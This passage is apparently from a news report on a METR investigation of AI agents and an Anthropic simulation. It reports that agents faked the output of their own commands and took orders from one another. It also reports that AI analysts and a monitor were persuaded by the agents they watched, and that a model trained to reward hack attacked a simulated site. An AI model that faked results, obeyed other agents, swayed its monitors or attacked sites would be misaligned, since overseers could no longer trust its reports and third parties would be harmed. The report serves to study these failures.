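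The logs call for some caution because agents had faked the output of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The AI analysts could also be too trusting. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, much as Mythos 5's reasoning had persuaded Anthropic's monitor. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model.

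The investigation did not cover how training led to this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from one another.

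Anthropic has some evidence on the role of training from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated site. Researchers also tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and it attacked the site in 38% of runs. So this kind of training can produce such an attack in at least one model. Finding out whether it did so in OpenAI's agents would require similar experiments on OpenAI's own model.
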